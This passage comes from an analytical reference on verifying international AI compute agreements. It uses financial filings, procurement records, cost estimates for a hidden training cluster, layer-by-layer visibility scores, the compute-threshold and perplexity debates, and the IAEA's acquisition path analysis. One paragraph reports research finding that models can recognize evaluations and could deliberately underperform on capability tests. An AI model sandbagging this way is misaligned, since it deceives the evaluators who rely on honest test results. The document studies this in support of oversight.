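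False accusations are another risk. Someone who stops publishing to care for a sick parent could look like a recruit to a secret project, and analysts might be quicker to suspect people of a particular nationality. A verifier could limit the harm by keeping names confidential, reporting only totals and never treating a gap in one person's publications as grounds for an accusation.

Financial rewards could tempt employees to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the verifier can confirm the allegation independently. They also mention offering whistleblowers asylum. This would be most valuable to someone reporting their own government, but that person would have to leave the country, and travel limits might prevent that.

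## Reading capital spending, procurement and company filings

A secret training project may need only a few hundred people, but somebody has to pay for its chips and buildings. The payments leave records with the buyer, the seller and often a lender. This table lists the main kinds in rough order of reliability:

| Record | What it can reveal | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts and securities filings | Capital spending, leases, future commitments | For large US companies, within 40 days of a quarter's end or 60 days of a year's end | Totals cover the whole company, and nobody audits most quarterly figures |
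| Loan and bond documents | Cost, owner and power of a particular site | Often before construction | Many are private |
| Public tenders | Buyer, chip model, quantity | Usually before delivery | The buyer may cancel, and secret programs don't publish |
| Customs data | Value and origin of imports | Usually a month or more after shipment | Product codes mix AI servers with other computers, and domestic chips don't appear |
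| Land and power contracts | Location and maximum size | Often a year or more before opening | The owner may never finish the site |
| Company announcements | Whatever the company wants known | Any time | The company may exaggerate |

Listed companies report quickly. Meta published its spending for July to September 2026 on October 21, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Private companies can withhold their accounts for much longer. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially sent US regulators a draft of its share-sale documents, but the public could not read them until October 26.

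Company accounts are a poor guide to where chips are. Epoch AI notes that about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from companies headquartered in Taiwan, but Nvidia attributed 76% of those companies' data center purchases to users in the United States and Europe.

Loan documents can describe a single site. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's new computing capacity. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU processors, and $15.2 billion for five named data centers with 1,428 megawatts of IT power. They expect to release the TPU money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so a verifier who could see each payment would have a dated record of deliveries. The size of a loan is a less reliable guide to the size of a site, since debt at the five data centers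 ranged from $7.7 million to $13.3 million per megawatt.

Announcements can still be useful if they contain a physical quantity. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Plans are weaker evidence. In January 2024 Meta said it aimed to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of the year, but it never confirmed that it did.

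### From dollars to chips

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, is a good test of whether spending can reveal computing capacity. Early in 2026 it forecast capital spending of $30–35 billion for the year, and its plans implied about 850 megawatts of new capacity.

1. **Start with the spending.** The middle of the forecast is $32.5 billion.
2. **Divide by the cost of a gigawatt.** Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for IT hardware and the rest for buildings, land, construction and other equipment. At that price, CoreWeave could add 739 megawatts.
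3. **Convert power to chips.** The Abilene campus has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At the same ratio, 739 megawatts is about 916,000 H100-equivalents.
4. **Compare.** The planned 850 megawatts would hold about 1.05 million, so the estimate from spending is 13% too low.

This comparison tests only the cost per gigawatt, because both chip estimates use the same ratio. CoreWeave's figures were also forecasts. The difference of about 138,000 H100-equivalents is still more than four times the size of the undeclared cluster in the worked case.

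Published cost estimates also vary widely. Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt and Nvidia gave $50–60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

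| Cost per gigawatt | Capacity for $32.5 billion | Difference from 850 MW |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion (Epoch AI, hardware only) | 1,083 MW | +27% |
| $35 billion (Bernstein) | 929 MW | +9% |
| $44 billion (Epoch AI, whole site) | 739 MW | −13% |
| $47 billion (Foxconn) | 691 MW | −19% |
| $50–60 billion (Nvidia) | 542–650 MW | −36% to −24% |

Rental income can be a better check on estimates of a company's chips than spending. Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's chip holdings from the chip counts and power capacity CoreWeave had disclosed, then calculated that they should have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices and 80% utilization. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

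### Buildings, leases and double counting

The first row of the table shows the effect of misjudging who paid for the building. Oracle, for example, leases its data centers and spends the "vast majority" of its capital budget on equipment. An analyst who divided that budget by the cost of a whole site would miss almost a third of the chips.

Timing causes another error because companies pay for some chips before they have anywhere to run them. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, but only 781,000 were in operation. Prepayments for next year's deliveries cause the same error because they appear in this year's accounts.

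Meta is harder to analyze than CoreWeave. Xinhua reports that Meta expects to spend $135–145 billion in 2026, which would buy 3.8 to 4.1 million H100-equivalents at $44 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's figures imply that Meta owned 2.2 to 3.9 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. Chip sales are growing fast enough that Meta could add that many in a year, but the estimate is probably too high because it assumes that 68% of the money goes to AI hardware. Purchases from Nvidia made up only about 30% of Meta's capital spending in 2024.

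Meta's spending figure also includes principal payments on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like loans. Those payments may be for equipment that is already running, while a new lease can add capacity long before most of its payments appear. According to Epoch AI, Meta has also signed deals to rent capacity from Google and CoreWeave, which will never appear in its capital spending.

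Renting makes it easy to count the same chips twice. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion, equal to about 19% of the cloud orders Amazon had yet to fulfill on September 30. Amazon's spending on chips to fulfill the contract is part of its capital spending and can appear again as revenue in a supplier's accounts. A verifier should therefore count chips at one point in this chain, preferably the owner, and use the other records only as checks.

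### Anthropic's $895 billion

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed an amended prospectus on November 2, 2026, with $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 20 gigawatts, or 25 million H100-equivalents, compared with Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million for the whole world.

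The calculation is wrong because a commitment to rent chips is different from the cost of buying them. Anthropic's payments extend to 2045, long enough for its suppliers to replace the chips several times, and rent also has to cover electricity, maintenance and profit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) breaks down the total:

- $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026.
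- $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, including that first year.
- $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or belongs to contracts that someone can still terminate.

Even with a firm commitment, chips may not arrive on time. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the agreed minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, but the two companies have to build that capacity first. Sean notes that Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft has not delivered.

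Some spending commitments add no chips to the world's stock. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029 to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. The chips at Colossus 1 were running before Anthropic rented them.

Current expenses are a closer guide to current capacity. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running an AI data center costs about $8.5 million per megawatt each year. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the third quarter was $9.86 billion, enough for roughly 4.6 gigawatts at that cost. Its actual capacity is probably lower, since suppliers want a profit and Anthropic told investors that its short-term rentals cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

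The total also changes quickly. Forlini counted $542–567 billion in the October 26 version, and the amended filing a week later gave $895.4 billion. By November 10 the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Reading this increase of more than $300 billion as new hardware would be a serious mistake.

### The price of 32,000 chips

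At $44 million per megawatt, the undeclared cluster in the worked case would cost about $1.8 billion with H100s. Pricing the chips separately, at $30,000 to $40,000 each plus the building, gives a similar $1.5–1.9 billion. The party could spend much less if it used newer chips or already owned the old ones:

| How the party gets the capacity | Approximate cost | Where the money might appear |
|---|---|---|
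| Buys 32,000 H100s and builds a site | $1.8 billion | Equipment purchases and construction |
| Buys 13,000 B200s and builds a site | $1.1 billion | Equipment purchases and construction |
| Builds a site for chips it already owns | $360–590 million | Construction only |
| Rents H100s for the run at $2 an hour | $140 million | A cloud company's revenue |

A large state could hide any of these sums. The United States publishes the total of its National Intelligence Program budget, which was $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024, but almost none of the details. The two most expensive options would take up about 1.5–2.5% of that total. Spreading the cost over two years or several ministries would make it even harder to detect from budget totals.

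Company accounts are not precise enough either. In late October 2026, Meta's forecast for its spending that year still had a range of $10 billion, enough to pay for at least five such clusters. A verifier looking for one cluster needs individual contracts and invoices.

### Chinese procurement notices

Public bodies in China, including some military units, publish notices when they seek bids or award contracts. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a CSET report by Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, searched thousands of Chinese military purchasing records and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. This was useful evidence of which suppliers the military depended on, but a count of 97 chips can't show whether the military had a large cluster elsewhere.

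Documents about civilian projects can reveal more. In 2025, Bloomberg News combined investment approvals, tender documents and company filings and found plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centers in western China, despite US export controls. The documents did not show how the companies would get the chips. As with Anthropic's commitments, a verifier would have to check deliveries or visit the sites to find out how many chips had arrived.

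Procurement notices are most useful when the buyer has no reason to hide the purchase. A university that needs eight servers may name the exact chip, because bidders have to know what to supply. A secret program can buy without a notice, and a government that learns analysts are reading its notices can stop publishing them. Analysts could then treat the missing notices as a clue, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov did in 1942 when he noticed that fission research had disappeared from American journals.

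### Investors and classified budgets

Listed companies disclose their spending because securities law requires it and investors want to know what they are buying. A false filing can lead to lawsuits and penalties. Private companies disclose less, which is why outsiders learned a lot about Anthropic only when it prepared to sell shares.

A state program doesn't report to shareholders, and its budget can be classified. Even in a market economy, a company's accounts may combine secret government work with ordinary sales. A verifier might learn more from the program's suppliers. Nvidia, for instance, attributed 15% of its data center revenue in 2025 to "sovereign AI", a marketing term for projects that build a country's own AI capacity. It named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as leading sources of this revenue, according to Epoch AI.

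Such disclosures give only broad categories, and they don't cover a state that buys from its own chipmakers. An agreement that relied mainly on published accounts would therefore expose some parties far more than others. Negotiators could reduce the imbalance by making every party hand over the same purchasing records, whatever its domestic law requires.

### Borrowing from anti-money-laundering rules

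Banks already look for hidden activity in payment records. They have to identify their customers, find out who really owns a company, and report suspicious transactions. American banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, so some criminals split their deposits into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Seferis and Fist borrow that term for training runs that a developer divides among cloud accounts.

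A similar system for AI would give chip sellers, cloud companies and lenders duties like those of banks. If 100 front companies split the purchase of the $780 million of hardware in the B200 cluster, each would buy about $7.8 million worth, an unremarkable order for a cloud company. A shared owner, lender or delivery address could reveal that the orders were connected. A more ambitious version would combine payment records with company registers, import records, building permits, electricity data and job postings.

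Wasil and colleagues include financial intelligence among their national technical means, but the broader system is still an outline. It would need rules for which transactions to report, a body that could receive reports from rival states, and an estimate of how many innocent buyers it would flag.

The system would work poorly if the party's own government were the offender, as would the cloud reporting that Seferis and Fist propose. Foreign banks and suppliers could still report payments for imported chips, but a party that bought domestic chips in its own currency might leave no financial record abroad.

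## Ranking the layers by visibility and by what they say about capability

An inspectorate can't watch all seven layers equally closely, so it has to rank them. Images and bank records can help it find chips, but governments would sign an agreement because of what AI models may be able to do. Each layer therefore needs two scores, one for how easily the inspectorate can detect objects in it and one for how much those objects reveal about capability.

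### Two scales

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies use to improve AI. They say reasonable experts should largely agree on how to apply a classification, which is a useful standard here too. Two analysts will score visibility alike only if they assume the same object size, the same access and the same behavior by the party. The scores below use the sizes in the worked case and assume that the party has not declared the object but makes no special effort to hide it.

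Visibility is the chance that the verifier singles out the object within 90 days. Putting a building on a list of a hundred possible sites doesn't count.

| Score | Visibility | Capability relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 10% | Uncertainty falls by less than 10% |
| 1 | 10–50% | 10–33% |
| 2 | 50–90% | 33–67% |
| 3 | Above 90%, and the verifier can measure what the rule restricts | More than 67% |

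Each layer gets two visibility scores. The first is for a verifier working from outside, using satellites, public records, intelligence and public products. The second is for a verifier with access through inspections, instruments at declared sites, sellers' records and interviews.

An object's capability relevance is the share of an analyst's uncertainty about the party's best model that is removed by learning about the object. Suppose an analyst who knows only the date estimates how well that model would score on a broad index of capability, with standard deviation σ₁. After learning about the object, the analyst estimates the score again, with a smaller standard deviation σ₂. Relevance is 1 − σ₂/σ₁.

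A suitable index already exists, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the statistical framework from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts many tests on one scale so that analysts can compare models that never took the same test.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 models with downloadable weights from their release dates and how well their underlying models predict text. Together, these explained 90% of the variance. The remaining standard deviation is √0.10, or 32% of the original, so uncertainty fell by 68%. Part of that reduction comes from the release date, which the analyst already knows, so text prediction alone would probably score 2.

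Analysts can check such estimates by backtesting, which means using older data to predict results that are already known. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested six forecasting methods this way in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). Some methods predicted a test score directly from training computation or release date, while others first estimated a model's general ability.

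### Scores for the seven layers

The scores are judgments made for this reference, not published measurements. Deployments and capabilities each have two rows because a model's release changes what a verifier can see.

| Layer and object | Visibility from outside | Visibility with access | Relevance | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: 32,000 H100-equivalents | 1 | 2 | 1 | Serial numbers can expose a gap that sales estimates miss; the same chips can train models or serve customers |
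| Facilities: a 42-megawatt site | 1 | 2 | 1 | The heat is visible, but so is that of many similar buildings; size limits what a site can do |
| Training runs: 10^26 FLOP at a declared site | 0 | 2 | 2 | Detection needs meters or records; larger runs tend to give better models, but methods differ |
| Data: the material used in the run | 0 | 1 | 1 | Copies leave few traces; a list of files doesn't show how good they are |
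| Weights: one copy | 0 | 1 | 3 | A copy fits on a disk; anyone who holds it can test the model |
| Deployments: public | 3 | 3 | 1 | Customers can find it; its existence alone says little about its abilities |
| Deployments: internal | 0 | 1 | 2 | It looks like customer service; the work it does hints at its abilities |
| Capabilities: released model | 2 | 2 | 3 | Anyone can test it, but a low score may mislead |
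| Capabilities: unreleased model | 0 | 1 | 3 | The verifier must first learn that the model exists |

The relevance score for training runs is the most open to dispute. A verifier learns more from a run's exact size than from knowing only that it stayed below 10^26 FLOP, and the latter would deserve a score of 1.

Visibility also depends heavily on size. For a hidden cluster of 320,000 chips, the facilities layer would probably score a 2 or 3 for visibility from outside, because few other buildings give off that much heat.

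### Does visibility fall as relevance rises?

A common view is that the layers a verifier can see best are the least informative about capability. This fits the UN Scientific Advisory Board's contrast between bulky hardware and easily copied data and algorithms.

The table partly supports this view. Every object with a relevance of 2 or 3 has a visibility of 0 from outside, except a released model. But chips and facilities have a visibility of only 1, because bulky equipment is easy to see in large amounts but a forbidden run needs only a small amount.

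It is harder to tell whether capability depends mostly on the less visible layers, because computing power clearly matters too. Denain (2025) found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that accuracy on two benchmarks rose with the computation used in training. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 still did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

Better data may explain much of that improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of training recipes and public data collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a 2025 run matches a 2019 run that used about 44 times as much computation. However, their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth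 of the threshold in the worked case, and their tests were relatively easy.

Data still gets a relevance of only 1, because a verifier could learn which files a developer used without knowing whether they were better than a competitor's.

A released model is the clearest exception to the common view, since a foreign government can buy access and test it. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report that public models are getting harder to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* makes the related point that when a model answers nearly every question correctly, the test shows only the least it can do and can't set an upper limit on its capability.

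Models may also notice that they are being tested. In November 2026, METR described experiments with 19 tests of models' behavior and 36 tests of their abilities. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake. Noticing a test is a bigger problem for tests of behavior, but a model that recognizes a test of its abilities could deliberately do badly.

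Chips are a different kind of exception, because they limit capability but predict it poorly. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so a country could have many chips and no leading model. But a party with only 1,000 H100s can complete no more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, whatever its software.

The ceiling limits computation, but the capability developers can reach under it rises as methods improve. A verifier who relies on the ceiling has to keep reassessing what the best developers can do with 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

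### Frontier models below the threshold

This question became urgent for the worked case in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. Anthropic's own article added that many used "considerably less", as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The totals include training after the initial run.

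A party with Anthropic's methods could therefore have released most of these models without declaring anything and still have complied fully. Inspectors would have correctly confirmed that no undeclared run had passed 10^26 FLOP, while the party's models kept improving.

backslashN considers this very bad news for agreements that rely on checking computation. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that one of them, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods could produce a model of the same level with a third of that. If so, the threshold would still catch the strongest models, but only just.

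McCandlish thinks a rule based only on a 10^26 FLOP threshold will miss capable models. McCandlish's example, according to IT之家, is a hacking incident that involved the model-sharing site Hugging Face and fell outside regulation for this reason. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. It believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, so the lower threshold would probably bring in more of its own models than theirs.

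Lowering the threshold makes the verifier's job harder:

| | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 6.9 million |
| H100s for 90 days | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| Power before cooling | 42 MW | 4.2 MW |
| Share of declared chip-hours | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| Runs that fit in 5% of declared chip-hours | 1.6 | 16 |

A 4.2-megawatt site is too small for satellites to pick out reliably, so visibility from outside would fall from 1 to 0. A declaration would be more relevant, because it would cover more of the models that matter. Negotiators who choose a threshold are therefore choosing between visibility and relevance.

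A verifier could count a company's total computation instead of single runs. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. A limit on single runs would leave nearly all of that spending unrestricted. Westover and Sheffield would instead limit the total computation that goes into improving capabilities, but then the verifier has to find out what each large job is for.

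Thresholds are still useful. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* recommends using them as a filter to identify potentially risky models, which regulators can then examine with tests and risk assessments. It also recommends updating the thresholds and adding other measures. The filter can still work if it flags some models that turn out to be harmless, but it fails when dangerous models stay below the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this is more likely to happen at 10^26 FLOP.

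### The dispute over perplexity

On November 30, OpenAI proposed limits that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested perplexity as the measure, which their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had championed a week earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that most other techniques only make use of that intelligence.

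Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For each token, the model gives a probability *p* to the one that comes next. The average of −ln *p* is the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Perplexity applies to pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions.

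OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, tested on its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Developers would reach a limit set 0.1 below the current best loss in four and a half years at the old rate, but in under eight months at the new one.

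The sudden change may come from a backlog of research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that two years of delayed research then arrived at once. With so few data points, a backlog is hard to distinguish from a lasting acceleration. The next few models should help, because a backlog would speed up progress only temporarily.

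Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomes OpenAI's data, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them: loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number by changing how they train or test a model, and a cap on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

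Figures for OpenAI's models illustrate the missing gains. The last column is AECI, the capability index that Anthropic uses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet o3 scores 12 points higher on capability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

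The longer record also supports Kaplan. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That was about when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A verifier watching only the loss would have missed most of that progress.

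In 2026 the opposite happened: loss began to fall faster while the capability indices stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers suggest models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This is only a hypothesis, from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

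There is also a real risk that developers will manipulate perplexity. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be very capable. Developers also test on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. A verifier could make the levels comparable by choosing the test text and keeping it secret. Ivanov's results hardly changed between code, web pages and other text, which suggests that the choice of text need not be a serious obstacle.

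On the shift toward reinforcement learning, Ivanov found that open models at the same perplexity still gained 6.9 ECI points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. On those figures, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because developers would put more effort into methods the cap doesn't restrict. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

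Perplexity may still be a better measure of capability than computation. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers it because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently, which a count of operations can't show. But perplexity is much harder for a verifier to obtain. Inspectors can estimate a run's size from chips and hours, but to measure perplexity they have to run the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which the developer usually keeps private.

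### Evidence from inside a developer

The best evidence about capability often comes from inside AI companies, and outsiders may be unable to check it. METR based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on internal evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Readers had only a graph of capability scores and METR's argument that a one-time jump alone could not explain it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with different trend lines and found that it also fitted a jump when a larger family of models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Both readings include an acceleration, and choosing between them would require data that METR was not allowed to publish.

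METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an earlier Anthropic risk report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. This problem would be harder to solve in an agreement between rival states. If inspectors saw the evidence but could not share it, the other parties would have to trust the inspectors instead of the developer.

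Developers can narrow this gap voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to what its own risk teams have. Such access could raise the visibility score of internal deployments and unreleased models in the table from 1 to 2, but only at companies that grant it.

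### Combining the scores

Ranking the layers by the product of the two scores would lead the verifier to ignore the models it knows least about. From outside, a released model would get 6, a public deployment 3, and chips and facilities 1 each. Everything else, including unreleased models, would get 0.

Multiplication also treats the scores as quantities, although they are only ranks. *General capability and capabilities generally* makes this point about capability scales: someone who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics is not 50% better than someone who scores 4. Viewed from outside, chips have a product of 1 and weights have a product of 0. If the four grades were numbered 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, both products would be 4.

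A grid avoids the arithmetic. This one uses the scores for a verifier with access:

| | Relevance 0–1 | Relevance 2–3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Visibility 2–3** | Chips, facilities, public deployments: count them routinely | Training runs, released models: examine each one |
| **Visibility 0–1** | Data: require records, but spend little on checking them | Weights, internal deployments, unreleased models: negotiate for more access |

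Multiplying the scores would push the objects in the lower right-hand cell down the list. Their low visibility is a reason to ask for whistleblower protection, instruments or resident evaluators. If the other side refuses, the government at least knows what it won't be able to see.

The grid still scores each layer separately, although some layers are more informative in combination. Suppose a test shows that a released model can help design a weapon, and its developer declared a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Together, the test and the declaration show what a run of that size can produce. The chip count, which scores only 1 for relevance on its own, then shows which other parties have enough hardware to do the same.

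## Tracing routes to a dangerous capability with the IAEA's method

A state would have to work through several layers in turn to get a forbidden AI system, for example by buying chips, building a site and training a model there. The IAEA plans its nuclear inspections around similar *acquisition paths*, which are sequences of steps by which a state could obtain what an agreement forbids. Its method is called acquisition path analysis.

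The IAEA used to focus on the material and facilities that states declared, and so failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. According to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), it decided to look at each state as a whole because of this failure. Under the resulting "State-level concept", the IAEA plans inspections around everything a state could do with its nuclear industry.

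Another weakness of the older system was that its lists of inspection activities left out what each activity was supposed to detect. The IAEA drew up these lists in the 1980s, when it studied how a state could divert material from each type of facility. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) acknowledges that inspections became more about completing the list than achieving its purpose.

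### From a list of paths to an inspection plan

Acquisition path analysis has five steps:

1. Analysts gather what is known about the state from its own reports, earlier inspections, open sources such as scientific papers, and other governments.
2. They list every technically plausible path by which the state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon.
3. They judge how feasible each step is and how long it would take, then rank the paths.
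4. They set a technical objective for each step, such as detecting undeclared reprocessing of spent fuel.
5. They choose inspection measures for each objective and put them into an annual plan.

Suppose a state has a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, secretly make it into targets, irradiate the targets in the reactor, and extract the plutonium at a hidden site. The IAEA would set an objective for each of these four steps. Inspectors don't have to meet all four, because detecting any one step would expose the path.

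The IAEA gives an objective higher priority if the state has the technical ability to complete the path, if the step is close to weapons material, if inspectors have a realistic chance of detecting it, and if the same objective covers several paths. It does not try to judge whether the state intends to follow any of them.

When the IAEA finds an inconsistency, it normally asks the state for clarification before accusing it of anything, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). It may then repeat its measurements, sometimes with part of a plant shut down for a recount, or request more access than inspectors usually have.

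### Turning the paths into a graph

The steps come from the IAEA's physical model, a technical description of the materials and processes that could lead to a weapon. For each process, the model lists indicators, which are pieces of information that analysts might find if a state were carrying it out.

In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues turn this model into a graph of points joined by arrows. Each point is a form of material, and each arrow is a process that converts one form into another. A state can divert material from a declared facility, misuse the facility, import material secretly or process it at a hidden site. If a state has no enrichment plant, analysts delete the arrows for misusing one but keep those for secret enrichment, because any state might build a hidden plant.

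The analysis then works as follows:

1. Experts grade each arrow from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The average is the arrow's weight.
2. Software finds every path to weapons material and adds up the weights along it. The total is the path's length, and a shorter path is more attractive.
3. The chance of missing a whole path is the product of the chances of missing its steps. If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting each of three steps, they miss the path 12.5% of the time.
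4. The software treats the choice of path and the choice of inspections as a game. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

The software keeps the long paths as well as the short ones, since a state might prefer a slow path that nobody is watching.

The chance of detecting activity at hidden sites is the hardest number to obtain. Listner and colleagues call it an unsolved problem and suggest four ways to estimate it:

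- **Borrow the figure from declared sites.** If a full set of measures detects 90% of violations there, assume the same for hidden sites, and 45% if only half the measures are in place. This is simple but almost impossible to validate.
- **Use Bayes' theorem** to calculate how likely a violation is, given the indicators found. Analysts need a starting probability that the state is cheating. Treating states equally would mean using the same probability for all of them, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.
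- **Count past successes and failures.** There are few known cases, and nobody can count the violations that were never discovered.
- **Combine the error rates of the stages of intelligence work**, from planning to reporting. If each of five stages has a 10% chance of missing a violation, the whole process misses it 41% of the time.

Researchers have continued to develop the graph method. *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) used the Iran nuclear deal as a case study. *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2018) presented a draft of software that several analysts could use at once.

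### Is the method subjective or unfair?

The rankings depend heavily on expert judgment. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed proposed methods and historical evidence and found that estimates of how long a path would take can be very uncertain and biased. Stomps (2025) adds in *Evaluating Nuclear Fuel Cycles with Incomplete Knowledge* that analysts have to measure subjective characteristics, such as how easy a step is to detect, which can change over time.

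The IAEA replies that its analysis is a structured technical method, with written guidance and committee review of new inspection approaches. It has since built software for the task. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that applies standard goals for covering each path and calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections needed to meet them. The tool should make analysts more consistent, but it can't correct a mistaken estimate that they all share.

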